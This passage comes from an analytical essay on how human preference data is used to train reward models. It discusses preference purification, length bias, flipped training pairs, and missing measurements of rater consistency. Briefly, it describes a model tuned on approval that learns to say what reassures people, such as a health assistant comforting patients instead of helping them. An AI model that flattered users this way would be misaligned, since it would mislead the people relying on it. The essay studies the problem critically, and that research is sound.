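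Economists have argued about the same issue. Many behavioural economists try to help people by working out what they would choose if they made no errors of reasoning, attention or self-control. In 2016 Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden called this "preference purification" and criticised it for assuming that each person has an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, obscured by psychological faults. A customer might take cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. Perfect logic and memory would not determine how much the customer should like cake, so the choice might still depend on the display even without any errors.

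Subtracting length bias from a reward model is a form of purification. It removes the part of the preference that looks like an error and treats the remainder as what raters really think. If the criticism of purification is right, the remainder may depend on context as much as the original choice did.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and other colleagues argued more broadly that preferences are the wrong target for AI systems. They said developers should instead align a system with standards suited to its social role, such as general assistant, and that the people the system affects should negotiate those standards. On this view, the right length for a medical answer depends on what patients can reasonably expect from a medical adviser. A rater's choice would be evidence about how well an answer meets that standard, but it would not define the standard.

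This approach avoids searching for a hidden preference, but people must still agree on the standards, and judges must still apply them. A doctor, a patient and an insurer may want different things from a medical adviser, and a judge who is supposed to reward clarity may still be impressed by length. Like written rubrics, the approach makes it easier to see who chose the standard.

The doubt about settled preferences also has limits. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, and that a developer can sometimes use a constructed preference. It is defensible to infer a weak preference for A if someone chooses A over B in 75% of contexts and the variation reflects reasonable considerations. It would be a mistake if the person had no view, or if the choices varied with something irrelevant, such as the order of the answers. Many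 errors also don't depend on preferences. A rater with no settled opinion about how gently a chatbot should correct people can still be wrong about whether a dose is safe.

According to the research that Ghafouri and colleagues review, stable preferences should last over time, survive changes in wording, predict what people choose and fit with related attitudes. A preference for long or short answers would be a good one to test. Researchers could ask people to choose between the two, repeat the question a month later in a different format, and record which answers the same people read to the end or act on. Preferences that passed would count strongly against the idea that raters invent them on the spot.

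The evidence is mixed. Ghafouri and colleagues tested three pairs of reworded requests, and about 71% of raters' pairs of harm scores differed by 15 points or less, so most of these judgements were fairly stable. Inconsistent scores would be less informative than consistent ones, because a careless rater with a real preference can also give inconsistent answers.

### What researchers fixed and what they left unmeasured

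Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the field has its priorities backwards, because researchers have put enormous effort into aggregating, modelling and learning from feedback, and very little into finding out whether that feedback reflects preferences at all. If they are right, describing biases as data errors may have encouraged researchers to correct the biases they could measure and leave the rest uncorrected.

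The repairs fit this description quite well. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traces several biases in preference models to what it calls training data artifacts, meaning features that differ between the chosen and rejected answers. To correct these biases, the researchers alter an answer to have more of an unwanted feature, label the altered version as worse than the original, and add the pair to the training data. The new pairs make it harder for a reward model to rely on that feature.

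A flipped pair looks like any other preference label, but it records the researchers' judgement. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs of equally accurate answers, and raters chose the longer answer in 620. Adding 240 flipped pairs in which the shorter answer wins would balance the data at 620 choices each. Adding 500 would reduce the longer answer's share to 41%, and a reward model would learn to score shorter answers higher. The researchers have to choose how many to add. If they aim for a balanced dataset, they have decided that v is zero, although the original 1,000 labels could not show whether it was.

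The data-quality view has still been useful. It led researchers to notice that reward models depended on length much more than raters did, and to develop corrections that sometimes produced better answers without a complete theory of human values. For example, a flipped pair is a sensible way to discourage pointless repetition, because hardly anyone would defend such repetition.

The missing measurements are harder to excuse. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, the more widely used preference datasets have no repeated items, wording variations or timing records, which would show how common non-attitudes are. They chose their two datasets because these at least let them find similar prompts rated by the same person. In 2023, Casper and colleagues reported that no public research had examined how the wording of instructions affects raters. There also seem to be no experiments with human raters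 that vary length while holding content fixed.

Standard tests do little to expose these gaps. Developers usually evaluate a reward model by how well it predicts new labels, or by asking people to judge the answers of a model tuned with it. Casper and colleagues point out that human approval is then both the training signal and the test, so the two tend to fail in the same way. If raters like being reassured, a model that reassures them will do well in both training and testing. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a health assistant that learns to say what patients find comforting in the moment instead of what helps them over time. To detect this, a developer would have to follow up with the patients, and nothing in a preference dataset would prompt them to do so.

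It doesn't follow that the term "data quality" caused the neglect. Length is easy to count under any theory, and repeating questions costs money without adding new prompts. Companies may also have made some of these measurements and kept them private. The difficulty does appear in the textbooks, since Bista explicitly warns that some tasks may have no single correct preference. One of Bista's exercises asks how to tell whether a reward model is rewarding verbosity rather than correctness, which is a good question when there is an answer key. The table of remedies is less helpful when two correct answers differ only in how much they explain.

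Researchers who saw human irrationality as an inference problem did not make these measurements either. Shah et al. and Chan et al. simulated people because nobody knew real people's true rewards, and Armstrong and Mindermann's argument needed no experiment. Christiano, who in 2015 had described the inference problem as wide open, later called RLHF a "basic solution" that would make it easier to work on harder alignment problems. Preference labelling gave researchers a large paid workforce that would answer almost any question, which IRL had lacked. Researchers mostly used this workforce to collect more comparisons, and seldom asked the same person the same question twice.
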